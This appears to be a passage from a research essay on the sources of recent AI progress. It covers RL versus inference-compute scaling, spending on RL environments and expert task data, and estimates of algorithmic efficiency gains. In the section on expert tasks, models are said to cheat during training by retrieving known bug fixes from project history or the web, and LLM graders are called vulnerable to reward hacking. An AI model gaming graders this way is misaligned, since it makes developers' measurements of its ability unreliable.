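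In February 2026 Epoch AI replied that Ord's data were too sparse to support strong conclusions, since the charts' axes have no numbers and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. It also argued that OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was a small part of training costs, and that better and more varied tasks had probably raised the returns to RL since then. If developers have doubled the slope for RL, as ScaleRL did in much smaller experiments, they have closed the gap between Ord's two slopes.

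However, Epoch AI accepted much of the argument. It agreed that when a model can solve a task at all, extra inference compute often seems to improve its results more efficiently than extra RL. Ord's figures may understate the returns to inference, because they mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best.

### A gain that needs both inputs

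Under Ord's exchange rate, RL and thinking time are substitutes. The o3 launch chart begins with an early version of o1 that had received a ten-thousandth of o3's RL compute. Taken literally, the exchange rate implies that this version could match o3 by thinking 100 times as long. OpenAI never released that version, so outsiders can't test the prediction, but it seems doubtful. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute, largely because it teaches them to make good use of longer outputs.

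If so, the gain can't be divided in a unique way. In this invented example, a model takes the same test before and after RL, with short and long answers:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 45% |
| After RL | 50% | 80% |

The total gain is 40 points. If the developer adds RL first and longer answers second, RL adds 10 points and thinking adds 30. In the opposite order, thinking adds 5 points and RL adds 35. RL's share is 25% one way and 88% the other, although nothing about the model has changed. As a formula, with R and L equal to 1 when the developer adds RL or long answers and 0 otherwise:

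score = 40 + 10R + 5L + 25RL

The last term, the interaction, is the 25 points that appear only when the model has both RL and long answers. Averaging the two orders gives RL 22.5 points and thinking 17.5, but this split is a convention and doesn't measure anything about the model.

Ord's calculation for Claude measures the effect of training first, at the older model's short output length, and this order attributes the least improvement to RL. Nobody knows how much the older model would have gained from writing 30 times as much. If it would have gained nothing, measuring the effect of length first would attribute all 34 points on MATH to training instead of 6.

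Ord's order suits questions about cost, because 28 of those points are available only to someone who pays for the extra tokens. It is less suitable for growth accounting, which estimates how capability responded to each input. Subtracting 28 points for longer thinking and calling the small remainder "the effect of RL" would understate RL's role in that response, since the model might not have been able to use those tokens without RL.

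*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies the same problem with a simple mathematical model that divides a fixed budget between training examples and attempts at answering. More training makes each later attempt more useful, until this effect levels off. Before that point, a calculation that assumes a fixed inference slope underestimates the value of more training.

The interaction can also be negative. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that could already reason at length, more RL on mathematics problems. They cut off every training attempt at about 8,000 tokens and gave no reward to unfinished ones. They then tested the model on AIME problems with different token limits:

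| Token limit in the test | Before the extra RL | After the extra RL | Apparent effect of RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22 |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41 |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22 |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | −9 |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22 |

The same training looks like a great success or a serious mistake depending on the token limit. Before the extra RL, the model hit an 8,000-token limit on 95% of the problems. Afterwards, it had learned to finish early and averaged only about 6,000 tokens, even with a limit of 64,000.

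The training did more than teach the model to stop in time. RL with a 4,000-token limit raised the score at that limit by 35 points, whereas interrupting the original model and making it answer raised it by only 9. Forcing the trained model to keep thinking didn't raise its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit. The training did little harm on GPQA, where the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored only 2 points below the original at the largest limit and used less than half as many tokens.

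This experiment used a small model and a deliberately tight limit, so it doesn't show that RL made o1 or o3 worse at long reasoning. But a developer who leaves too little room for reasoning during training can weaken the ability that made the first reasoning models successful.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied the token limit during RL on arithmetic tasks but tested every model with the same limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the training limit beyond about 256 tokens stopped helping on familiar problems but kept improving results on an unfamiliar kind. A higher limit during training can therefore have benefits that a test on familiar problems would miss. Even with the same test limit, though, models trained with a higher limit may write longer answers.

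### Newer models with the same token budget

A better test of progress in training is whether new models outperform old ones when both use the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues showed that RL alone can produce this kind of improvement. Before training their model to write programs, they used RL to train it to judge whether existing programs were correct. With answers of about 70,000 tokens, the model solved about 38% of the problems, compared with 33% without the earlier stage.

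For released models, the comparison requires a whole curve of scores against spending. As METR (2026) explains in a note on measuring ability, if all models had the same relative costs for different scores, each new generation would only shift the curve to the left. A single number, such as "three times fewer tokens", would then fully describe the improvement. But if new models can reach scores that old ones can't reach at any price, that number leaves out part of the progress.

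McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same tools and up to 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also used AISI's earlier results from ten models on hacking exercises. They divided the improvement between generations into three parts:

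- **Reach**, or the share of tasks a model could solve in at least two separate attempts, rose on all six benchmarks in the comparison.
- **Reliability**, or how often it succeeded on those tasks, rose on five of the six.
- **Efficiency**, or how few tokens it needed for them, improved on four of the six.

The improvement was mainly in which problems the models could solve and how reliably they solved them. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger thinking budgets. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that training substitutes for longer thinking at a constant rate, though the test used only 12 problems from the benchmark.

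These gains at equal budgets are good evidence that the models themselves improved, but they don't isolate the effect of RL. The developers could have made other changes between versions, including to the base model. For OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2, better post-training is the more likely source of the gains, because pretraining loss barely fell in that period. Two models that use the same number of tokens may also use different amounts of compute, since a larger model uses more FLOP per token.

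AISI's cybersecurity tests measured progress with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is roughly a sixfold increase per year. This rate covers only one field, and without a comparable rate for earlier years, it can't show whether progress accelerated.

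The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For the best recent models, the larger budget raises the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. An evaluator who increases the budget over the years will therefore measure faster progress than one who keeps it fixed, even if both test the same models.

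### The falling price of a fixed score

Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how long the cost of extra thinking lasts. Ord says users must pay it every time they want the higher performance. Epoch AI replied that the price of reaching any given level of performance soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2, so the cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold per year at that rate.

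Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range from a large collection of benchmark prices. A LessWrong analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, found a much faster fall, equivalent to about 64-fold per year. It reports that GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task on the WeirdML programming tasks, while a later open model matched its score for about $0.0014 per task. However, the analysis applied summer 2025 prices to models released earlier, and its estimated halving time ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 months depending on how the line was fitted.

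Falling prices are strong evidence against the claim that reasoning will stay expensive. They are weaker evidence about why scores rose, because prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits. The drop in tokens used on FrontierMath is more informative, since cheaper chips can't reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Developers had evidently made their models better at using thinking time, whether through RL or something else.

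Part of the trend may also exist only on benchmarks. Many cheap models are distilled from stronger ones, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It expects that models below some size can't be capable general agents, which would eventually slow the fall in price.

When o4-mini reached 27% on FrontierMath, it used 43 million tokens. Growth accounting for the period up to that date should count those tokens as inference compute, even though the price later fell.

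### Longer thinking and longer tasks

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a bigger job, just as a person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's. Not every extra token should therefore count as a hidden input, at least for measures such as METR's time horizon. The post proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model completes tasks eight times as long at eight times the cost, that fraction hasn't changed, and the gain hasn't come from putting more effort into each piece of work.

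AISI compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve them, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The number of tokens rose nearly in proportion to the human time, with considerable variation between tasks. Agents therefore use more tokens on long tasks partly because those tasks involve more work.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented curves, so the size of the effect remains an open question. The argument doesn't cover the early gains on mathematics tests. Claude 3.7 wrote up to 30 times as much as its predecessor on the same MATH problems. Those problems would take a person no longer than before, so the extra tokens were a real increase in input.

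## Spending on training environments, graders and task data

Much of the compute that goes into RL would be wasted without good tasks for the model to practise on. Making those tasks takes work by programmers and subject experts, which FLOP counts don't include. In 2026 AI developers are probably spending $3 billion or more on human-made training data of all kinds, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone spend on research compute. But the boom in paid environments came too late to explain the first reasoning models.

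### From a fixed bug to a training task

Much of the public detail about this market comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and whatever determines the results, such as a set of files or a simulated website. A task is a prompt that gives the model a goal, together with a grader that scores the outcome.

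For a coding task, the easiest starting point is a bug that somebody has already fixed. Kourabi and Patel describe how a public collection of Python tasks called SWE-rebench does this, and they expect that the leading companies work in a similar way:

1. Software collects about 450,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.
2. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough and that add or change tests.
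3. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
4. The software installs the project in a container, an isolated computing environment, and runs the tests before and after the original fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and no other test breaks.

Fewer than 5% of the pull requests pass these checks, leaving 21,336. In training, the model receives the project as it was before the fix and a description of the problem. It can read and edit files and run commands. The grader then runs the tests, and the attempt succeeds if the tests that failed before the fix now pass and the rest still pass.

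Few real changes qualify, so a project called SWE-smith adds bugs to working code instead. For example, it prompts a language model to introduce a subtle error, or it deletes a loop. It keeps the bug if an existing test then fails. Developers can use both methods on the same code. According to Kourabi and Patel, demand for private code is so high that companies seem to be buying failed start-ups just to turn their code into tasks.

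Office work has no comparable stock of solved problems with tests attached. To train a model to make a pivot table of revenue by region from raw sales records, for example, programmers first have to build a spreadsheet program that behaves like Excel. Someone who knows the work then supplies the records, the prompt and a correct table, which the grader compares with the model's table. The program is expensive to build, but it can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one.

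Many office tasks don't have one correct result. If the model has to turn a short brief into slides, for example, the grader is usually another language model that scores the slides against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Like the older reward models, such a grader is vulnerable to reward hacking.

### What developers pay experts to do

The programmers who build training environments may not know what a good tax return or contract looks like, so AI developers hire accountants, doctors, lawyers and other specialists, mostly through firms such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake. These experts design tasks, write reference solutions and rubrics, and sometimes grade the AI's attempts. In October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

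A second expert may also solve the task without seeing the reference solution. This matters most for hard tasks. If an AI model fails every attempt, the task could be too difficult for the model, or it could be impossible because the prompt leaves out a necessary fact. If the expert solves it, that rules out the second explanation.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. Under the usual method, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, developers may drop the task in favour of harder ones. One interviewee would still include some tasks with a pass rate of zero, since they can become learnable later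 in the run.

The interviewees' biggest concern was cheating, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A model fixing a bug might find the original fix in the project's history or search for the solution online. The builder has to block these shortcuts, let a model try again, and look for new ones. One founder said this took "many many iterations".

Most of the work is therefore checking, which is hard to expand. One founder called maintaining quality while growing the "number one bottleneck", and another said it was the only thing keeping their company from earning more. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to supervise them and make sure they aren't letting a chatbot do the work.

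Data quality can be very poor when nobody checks it. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a 5-million-yuan order (about $740,000) that passed through several layers of subcontractors. The people at the bottom, who received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, labeled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Chinese developers now train with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't.

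虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using the well-known coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked. Broken tests make benchmark scores misleading, but they could do more harm in RL, because a grader that rejects correct solutions trains the model to avoid them.

### What a task costs

Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, though a very complex software task can in rare cases cost $20,000. Chinese prices look similar. 虎嗅网 reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of a complex piece of work.

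These prices don't buy much expert time. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, about $1,330 of the price of a $2,000 task would go to the expert, which would pay a lawyer charging $400 an hour for a little over three hours, while a $200 task would pay for about 20 minutes.

Environments add to the cost. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. If each copy is used for 200 tasks, it adds $100 or $1,500 per task. Developers pay once and can reuse the copy for later models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of simple website copies, and at $20,000 each, 500 would cost only $10 million.

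Exclusivity also raises the price of a task. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer might therefore pay $200 for a task that rivals can also buy, or close to $1,000 for exclusive access. The extra $800 buys an advantage over competitors but adds nothing to what the model can learn, so even accurate spending figures are an imperfect measure of how much training material a developer has bought.

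### How much compute goes into each task

Why would a developer pay $2,000 for one exercise? Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks, argues that the compute used on a task costs even more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated it as follows:

- One attempt would soon take about 500,000 tokens, up from about 100,000 in August 2025.
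- At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, one attempt costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
- If the developer uses the task in five training or research runs, the total is $2,400.

They argue that saving $1,000 on a task makes little sense if it wastes $2,400 of compute. They predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. In interviews about five months later, Barber and Denain found that only the highest prices were in that range.

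Several of the inputs are doubtful. Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but the revised R1 paper gives 16 attempts per question, which lowers the estimate to $600. The $15 is a selling price, so it measures the revenue xAI could have earned by using its chips to serve customers, which can be far more than the chips cost to run. However, it covers only generating the attempts, and updating the model adds to the cost.

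In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, gives a much lower range of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task.

| Estimate | Cost of one attempt | Attempts per task, over all runs | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, August 2025 | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Mechanize, forecast for a year later | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
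| The same forecast with R1's group size | $7.50 | 80 | $600 |
| Greenblatt | $0.10 to $1 | 100 to 1,000 | $10 to $1,000 |

Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within Greenblatt's range, so the main disagreement is over the cost of one attempt. A reader on Redwood Research's blog, who assumed around 10,000 attempts, thought Greenblatt's figure was 10 to 100 times too low. That many attempts seems more plausible for an environment with many tasks than for a single task.

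DeepSeek's case suggests how much task costs can vary. It used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. If its RL budget was about $530,000, as one reading of its paper implies, it spent at most about $20 on compute per coding task. At $200 to $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million, or about 10 to 90 times the compute budget. DeepSeek didn't have to pay this, because programmers had already fixed the bugs and written the tests for their own purposes. Neither the FLOP count nor DeepSeek's accounts include that work.

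### Estimating the total

Anthropic had talked about putting more than $1 billion into environments over the next year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information. This report, cited by Barber and Denain, gives the largest single figure for environments. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments themselves. But Anthropic may not have spent that much, and neither the final amount nor the number of tasks is public.

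Vendors' revenues give another way to estimate the total. Mercor had $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models (Weinberg and Hornstein, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and it told investors to expect a rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Chinese account of the same documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). If the rate rises steadily, Mercor will take in about $1.2 billion in the second half and $1.8 billion over the year. Model makers would pay about $1.6 billion of that.

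Surge earned about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report cited by 虎嗅网, while Kourabi and Patel put its annual rate closer to $1 billion in January 2026. This brings the total for the two firms to $2.6 to 2.8 billion. Handshake, Turing and more than 35 environment start-ups would add to this, though most are small. The total for 2026 is therefore probably $3 billion or more, but half of it depends on a forecast that Mercor made while seeking investment and on an old figure for Surge.

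Mercor's gross revenue is the right figure for estimating what AI developers spend, because they pay for its contractors too. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of that revenue, which leaves the company with $600 to $800 million of its $2 billion annual rate, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. Adding the contractors' earnings to the gross figure would count the same money twice. Adding a vendor's revenue to that of its subcontractors would also double count, which is a real risk in China, where one order can pass through several firms.

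Vendors can sell the same task to several developers if the sales are non-exclusive. If four developers each pay $500 for a task, an estimate of costs should count the full $2,000, but an estimate of how much training material exists should count the task only once.

Valuations are an even less useful measure of spending. The valuation of AfterQuery, which sells training data, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. Its customers can hardly have increased their spending tenfold in five months. 虎嗅网 describes the high valuations of Chinese data companies as a bet on next year's growth, since Chinese developers' total budget for advanced data is only 1 to 2 billion yuan, or about $150 to $300 million.

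Even that budget is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms alone. The estimates may define the category differently, and the Forbes figure does not list spending on RL environments separately.

### Task data next to research compute

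OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. OpenAI has since raised its forecast of total spending through 2030, so the actual figure for 2026 may be higher. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million a year for training data, and OpenAI expected that spending to fall. The forecast may predate the boom in environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does, so OpenAI would be spending more than $1 billion if Anthropic carried out its plan.

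Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 reports $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). These costs include serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that share still holds, Anthropic is spending about $11 billion a year on research compute.

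The operating costs implied by the prospectus could easily include $1 billion of spending on data. Revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17 billion in the half-year, of which $8 billion was for things other than compute and infrastructure. That $8 billion also includes salaries and sales costs, and the amount spent on data can't be determined from it.

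The accounts of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai give tighter upper limits on spending on purchased data. Epoch AI divides their 2025 costs into research compute, compute for customers, staff and a remainder. The remainder was $86 million for MiniMax over nine months and $48 million for Z.ai over six. It should include purchased data, along with marketing, rent and many other costs.

| Company | Data spending | Research compute | Data as a share of research compute |
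|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | $0.5 billion (forecast of uncertain date) to $1 billion or more | $19 billion (projected) | 3 to 5% or more |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $1 billion (discussed) | About $11 billion | About 9% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Less than $86 million | $142 million | Less than 61% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Less than $48 million | $183 million | Less than 26% |

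The data column omits in-house work, which appears as salaries, and data that some developers get almost free from their own products. Developers are bringing more of the work in-house. OpenAI is building its own team, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" from the start. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks, and Google can see how people use its spreadsheets and documents. The compute column may also include some data spending, because the figure for Anthropic's research compute in 2025 comes from a press report of what it spent on "training its models", which could include data.

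The shares also depend on which compute spending is used for comparison. Research compute includes pretraining and a great many experiments. If each $1,000 task uses $2,400 of RL compute, the tasks cost over 40% as much as that compute. On Greenblatt's lower figures, the tasks could easily cost more than the compute. A budget that is small relative to OpenAI's $19 billion may therefore be a large part of the cost of RL.

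### Can better tasks explain the gains?

Tasks probably matter a great deal, because RL works by comparing attempts and the model learns nothing from tasks it always passes. A developer who increases RL compute tenfold therefore needs new tasks at the right difficulty. Mechanize describes data and compute as complements for this reason. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument follows from how RL works.

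The variety of training tasks probably matters more than their number. Tan and colleagues found that RL can reuse mathematics problems many times, so a developer with 10,000 good problems may gain little from another 10,000 of the same kind. But the benefits of training on mathematics barely carried over to code or science, so making a model better at spreadsheets may well require spreadsheet tasks.

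Progress has also been fastest where tasks are most plentiful, in mathematics and coding. Mathematics problems need no elaborate environment, and GitHub is full of code with tests. But both fields are also the easiest to grade automatically, so this pattern can't separate the effect of having many tasks from that of having reliable graders. The slower progress on writing and judgment can't separate them either.

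Office software is a better place to look, because developers couldn't train on it at scale until someone built the environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from American vendors played a "huge part" in the improvement of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They attribute the models' advertised gains at making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional RL in such environments. They don't compare either model with a version trained without the purchased environments, so this is informed opinion. AI developers who test suppliers' data by training with and without it must have far better evidence, but they haven't published it.

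The timing fits less well. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, which were fairly easy to obtain, and the reported discussions at Anthropic came a year after the o1 preview. Expensive copies of Slack and Salesforce can't explain the jump from GPT-4o to o1, though they may have contributed to later progress on agents.

It is also unclear whether total spending on data accelerated. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and Surge had about $1.2 billion. Their combined revenue of about $2.6 billion roughly equals the 2026 estimate for Mercor and Surge. Several developers largely stopped buying from Scale after Meta took a large stake in it, so some of Mercor's fivefold growth probably came from business that Scale lost. The comparison is rough, because Scale's revenue may include work unrelated to language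 models and the totals omit smaller firms, which have grown. Even so, the totals show no growth close to the tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3.

The kind of data developers buy seems to have changed. They used to pay mostly for labels and people's preferences between answers, and they now pay for tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times. If the new data are much more useful per dollar, capability could rise quickly without a large rise in spending. In growth accounting, most of that gain would count as better technique.

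The small share of spending that goes to tasks is also evidence against them as an explanation for the apparent acceleration, though weaker evidence than it seems. If inputs are weighted by their share of costs and task data has a 10% share, a tenfold increase in task data would have the same effect as a 26% increase in all inputs. But cost shares are reliable weights only if developers can buy as much of each input as they want. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, vendors could sell more good tasks if they could make them. One more good task may therefore be worth considerably more than its price.

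Greenblatt doubts that better training environments will speed up progress beyond the existing trend. In 2025 some people argued that developers had so far used poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones. Greenblatt replied that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, and that further improvements would be needed just to keep the trend going.

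The reply rests on the view that steady technological progress comes from a long series of advances, many of which look exceptional to the people working on them. A company that puts more effort into environments takes that effort away from something else that was probably almost as useful. Only an advance much better than the usual alternatives would break the trend, and Greenblatt counts one or two of these in AI in about 20 years: deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.

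This argument is more persuasive about 2026 and later than about the original acceleration. If the trend already includes the benefit of better environments, we can't use it to measure that benefit. Greenblatt also allows that progress could exceed the trend if companies hadn't yet gotten much value from good environments and these turned out to be a far better use of money than the alternatives. Greenblatt saw little public evidence for this in 2025.

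Up to 2025, better tasks probably made RL compute more productive rather than causing a separate acceleration. Some of the gain from o1 to o3 may therefore have come from better tasks.

Tasks can also improve a model without adding to its RL compute, because developers use successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. One founder said companies behind the leaders often prefer this because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and an investor in the environment company Prime Intellect, saying he is optimistic about environments but pessimistic about RL. If he is right, environments could remain valuable after developers find a better way to train models on them.

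### When AI writes the tasks

AI already helps make tasks. A language model writes the installation instructions in SWE-rebench and some of the bugs in SWE-smith, and a few companies are trying to have models write rubrics. These methods make tasks much cheaper to produce, at least where a program can check the result. Mechanize expects leading developers to move away from mass-produced tasks because they are less varied and models learn less from them, but Mechanize sells hand-made tasks, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

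Automation makes the supply of training tasks harder to measure by spending. When a model writes a task, the cost moves from the data budget to the compute budget, where it may count as research or synthetic data and not appear in the cost of the final training run. Spending on human data could therefore fall while the supply of good tasks grows. An analyst who measured the supply by spending would then think it was shrinking and credit better methods for gains that came from more good tasks.

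Some suppliers sell AI-written data as expert work, according to 虎嗅网. Spending on this data therefore overstates the human input. If a strong reasoning model wrote the data, training on it may also pass on some of what that model learned through RL, as distillation does.

Greenblatt thought in 2025 that AI was still far from building good environments mostly by itself. Because human engineers need perhaps a few days to make a high-quality new type of environment, Greenblatt guessed that an AI would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, and expected AI to reach that level in around three years. Progress has been quick, and on AISI's hacking tasks the best recent models, given a large token budget, are already less than one doubling short of that level.

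Hacking exercises have a clear test of success, though, whereas designing a good task requires judgment about what is worth testing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the people best at designing tasks are probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used". AI models did badly at similar work in METR's November update.

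## Statistical estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from methods

Several studies estimate how much AI progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. They usually express the contribution of methods as a yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. Central estimates range from about 2 to 60, and none of the studies has good figures for RL compute. One of the best documented studies finds a gain of about sixfold a year. Including RL barely changes that figure if RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and roughly halves it if RL used the same amount.

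### How the sixfold estimate works

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the same S-shaped formula as the index, but in different units. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. One unit equals about 24 ECI points, because the two models used to set the ECI scale are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale.

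To separate compute from methods, they assumed that:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute. The residual b is interpreted as the quality of a model's algorithms.

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Meta's Llama families come close, because Meta trained several sizes of each with the same recipe. In Epoch AI's latest data, the largest Llama 2 model used about ten times as much compute as the smallest and scores 15 ECI points higher. Among the Llama 3.1 models, a 50-fold increase in compute raised the score by 14 points, or only 8 per tenfold increase. Ho and colleagues averaged the slopes of three Llama families and got 0.168, equivalent to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase.

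They then calculated b for each model with a compute figure. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain 0.297 from compute alone, a developer would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much compute.

Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Methods supplied 0.3 units of that, a little over half, and growth in training compute supplied the other 0.25. The compute share corresponds to training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, close to the roughly fourfold growth in other estimates.

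The estimate depends heavily on the slope. With Llama 2's slope alone, the efficiency gain would be 4 times a year, and with Llama 3.1's it would be 20. A lower slope means that compute explains less of the progress and methods explain more. The full range is 1 to 50. Taking the slope from all models at once gives 2.7, but this counts some of the benefit of better methods as an effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20, but it is also hard to separate the two effects this way.

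### Which compute figures it uses for reasoning models

Ho and colleagues wanted to use the compute of each model's final training run, which should include RL, but Epoch's database often has only a pretraining estimate and has no reliable figure for o1. They also describe reasoning models as an algorithmic improvement. The gains from reasoning models therefore count toward b, except for any part explained by RL compute that was included in the data.

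According to the study, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues mention the pair as a warning against extrapolating from such comparisons, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year.

The paper excludes models known to be distilled, because their compute figures would omit the compute used to train the teacher. This removes some of the models that benefited from RL done on another model, but companies rarely say what they distilled. The paper suggests that even o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. It also leaves out the compute that developers used to generate synthetic data, because the amounts are unknown.

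### Estimates that stop at pretraining

Older estimates avoid the RL problem because they measure how well models predict text, which RL doesn't improve. The standard one, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in all. Algorithms for other computing problems often improve more slowly, at a rate equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years.

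That study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this and related biases could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold, and others they found in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10. Multiplying separately measured gains also exaggerates the total. In one comparison, the product was 21.7, but the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9.

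The large gains appeared when they varied the scale. Compared with an LSTM, the older network design, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The two changes behind the 88% figure are the switch to the transformer, which supplied a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text, which supplied a factor of 3.7.

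This makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopted the transformer in 2017 and afterwards only bought more compute. Its methods would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against its own first transformer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to grow. If so, researchers might have found other improvements had compute not grown.

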